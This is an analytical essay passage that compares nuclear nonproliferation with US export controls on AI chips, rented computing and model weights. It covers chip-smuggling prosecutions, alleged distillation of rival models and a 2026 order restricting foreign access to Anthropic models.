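The UN Security Council tried to close this gap in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member. Each state must forbid private actors from making, acquiring or trading nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It must also guard related materials and control their export and transit. A committee collects reports on what states have done, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. Malaysia did not pass a full export control law until 2010. In July 2025 it used that law to require permits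 for exports of American AI chips.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 does not cover AI, and China could veto a similar resolution on AI chips. The main American controls target China, so the United States has to enforce them mostly through its own law and a few allies.

| Nuclear item | Nearest AI equivalent | Who enforces the control | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips | The US Commerce Department, with checks by sellers | Front companies and resale through other countries |
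| Enrichment plants | Rented computing | Data centre operators and chip exporters, under American rules | Hidden owners and rentals below the limit |
| Centrifuge and weapon designs | Model weights | Mostly the developer | Theft, publication and copying from a model's answers |

Stolen model weights are a bigger proliferation problem than stolen centrifuge designs, because anyone with enough chips can run the weights immediately, while a country that stole a design still had to build the centrifuge.

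### Chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip two generations behind the company's best. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. Officials now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal.

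A chip qualifies only if its total processing performance is below 21,000. This is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,800. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half its shipments to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred. But according to CNA, Trump suggested in November that Blackwell sales might be possible in two or three years, once the chips were no longer the most advanced. American policy therefore aims to keep China a few years behind rather than deny it the technology permanently.

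The US government approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The Chinese government then held back most of the chips because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, 20 times the number needed to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three months. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why.

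Some buyers have allegedly obtained servers without licences. Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) describes charges against a senior vice president of Super Micro, an American server maker, and two associates. Prosecutors say the men had a company in South-East Asia order $2.5 billion of servers and diverted at least $510 million worth to China. The men allegedly set out fake equipment for auditors to count. Super Micro, which prosecutors did not charge, said the alleged conduct broke its rules. Scher and colleagues' figures imply a price of about $31,000 per H100 chip, so $510 million would buy about 16,000 of them. That many chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six months.

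Other cases are smaller. Four people charged in November 2025 allegedly used a front company called Janford Realtor (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, 2025). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) finds legitimate-looking companies, relabelled goods and transit points in South-East Asia across five prosecutions. Khan's suppliers worked in much the same way, but they had to have thousands of parts made to order, whereas a chip smuggler only has to resell a finished product.

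Nvidia says it does not service smuggled equipment and that building a data centre from it is very difficult. But a study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest developers trained them on Blackwell chips. If the method is sound, investigators can use a published model as evidence of how its developer made it. The patterns would not show where the chips were, however, and until recently a Chinese company could rent them abroad.

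### Rented computing

BIS used to advise that supplying computing power was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains how a rule that took effect on 19 November changed this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know the centre will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The same limit applies to companies based in other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence.

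The limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 per cent of full speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could not train a frontier model with them but could still answer a great many users' questions. The rule counts data centres together if they share work, which should catch a training run split across several sites. But a company that rented 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators to run a chatbot might stay within the limit.

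Exporters and data centre operators must do most of the checking. They must find out who ultimately owns each customer, and exporters must treat a data centre's failure to provide enough information as a warning sign. A front company with a well-hidden owner could pass these checks. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient's parent company is American. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would give officials a way to find customers that exporters had missed.

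Resolution 1540 requires each government to police the companies on its own territory. The American rule applies directly to foreign operators, including some that had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale doubts that existing law clearly gives BIS this power, because BIS had backed a bill to grant it that Congress has not passed. The rule seems to restrict something Chinese companies valued. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", and the Chinese government promised countermeasures.

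### Weights and answers

The United States no longer has an export control specific to model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration did not enforce it, and the November rule removed the control on weights, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Developers still have commercial reasons to guard their weights.

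A competitor can also use distillation, training its own model on a rival model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which means many accounts could have passed for busy customers.

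Anthropic's evidence comes from its own records, and the company gains if governments restrict its competitors. Critics point out that American developers trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission. Companies also routinely distill their own models, and a company that copies another's answers still needs chips and skilled engineers. But the accusations are plausible, and the problem is hard to solve because a developer cannot sell answers without revealing them. It can block suspicious accounts and refuse customers in China, but it has no equivalent of the customs officers who seized Scomi's parts.

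### The order of June 2026

A government can act quickly when a company keeps the weights and sells only access. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans, to make sure it complied. It also asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access in every region, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

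The suspension was brief, but it showed that Washington could withdraw a model worldwide within hours. No supplier could have recalled Khan's drawings that way. The order was also a blunt control, because it took the models away from allies and from Americans using them for defence. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

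Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government has not published the order. Other developers therefore cannot tell which capabilities would lead to a similar order, and foreign customers have one more reason to prefer models they can download and keep.

### What a few months of delay can buy

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate for the research organisation Epoch AI that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the US government denies a foreign buyer a closed model, the buyer can expect to download a roughly equally capable one about four months later. The estimate describes general capability, so the lag for a particular skill, such as breaking into software, could be longer or shorter.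 Developers also have stronger models that they have not released. Nobody knows how short the lag would be without chip controls, so the estimate does not prove that the controls have failed.

In AI Frontiers, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that nonproliferation is the wrong model for AI. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium met that condition, but chips meet it only for now, because Chinese companies can learn to make them and every restriction gives those companies more reason to try. Horowitz and Kahn add that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. If freely available models are good enough for most commercial, criminal and military uses, controlling the best ones will achieve little.

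Defenders of controls can reply that delay is enough, and Horowitz and Kahn themselves accept that export controls buy a window of time. They say the question is then what to do with it. Suppose a new model can find a certain set of flaws in widely used software, and defenders get it first. If they take h months to fix half of the remaining flaws, and attackers get a comparable model after L months, the share still open to attack is

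(1/2)^(L/h)

If a browser maker fixes half its remaining flaws every two months, 25 per cent are still unfixed after a four-month delay and 6 per cent after eight months. If water utilities take a year to fix half of theirs, 79 per cent are still unfixed after four months. A short delay therefore helps those who can fix flaws quickly much more than the owners of old equipment, who gain very little from it.

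AI's value rises gradually with its capability, which also counts partly in favour of controls. A rival that stays four months behind is at some disadvantage for as long as the gap lasts, even though it keeps improving. With a nuclear weapon, most of the advantage of delay ends on the day the rival gets one. But some dangers from AI do have a threshold. If a free model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, it makes little difference that closed models are better. A four-month gap only postpones that kind of danger, and governments would have to use the time to strengthen other defences, such as checks on who orders synthetic DNA.

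### Profit from secrecy and profit from spread

Chip makers earn more when their technology spreads. Nvidia called the AI Diffusion Rule "unprecedented and misguided" on the day it was announced, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for sales to China until he resigned in November 2026. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for the chips. If she is right, export controls cost a chip maker least during a shortage, and it will resist them more once supply catches up.

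The government also has an interest in sales, because H200s bound for China pass through the United States and incur a 25 per cent import duty there. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say the head of BIS pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. Officials justified the sales as a way to strengthen the American technology industry. Governments that exported reactors had a similar conflict of interest, but they were not selling to the country they most wanted to hold back.

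Leading AI developers profit from secrecy because customers pay for access to the best model. A developer a few months behind cannot charge as much, so it may gain more by giving its model's weights away to attract users, engineers and buyers for its other services. This incentive can reverse if the developer catches up. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models but kept some of the most capable ones closed.

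American export controls can slow the training of Chinese open-weight models by restricting chips, but they cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has trained. Beijing could order its developers to keep their weights secret. It would have more reason to do so if it feared what criminals might do with them inside China, or if Washington offered something in return, such as access to chips.
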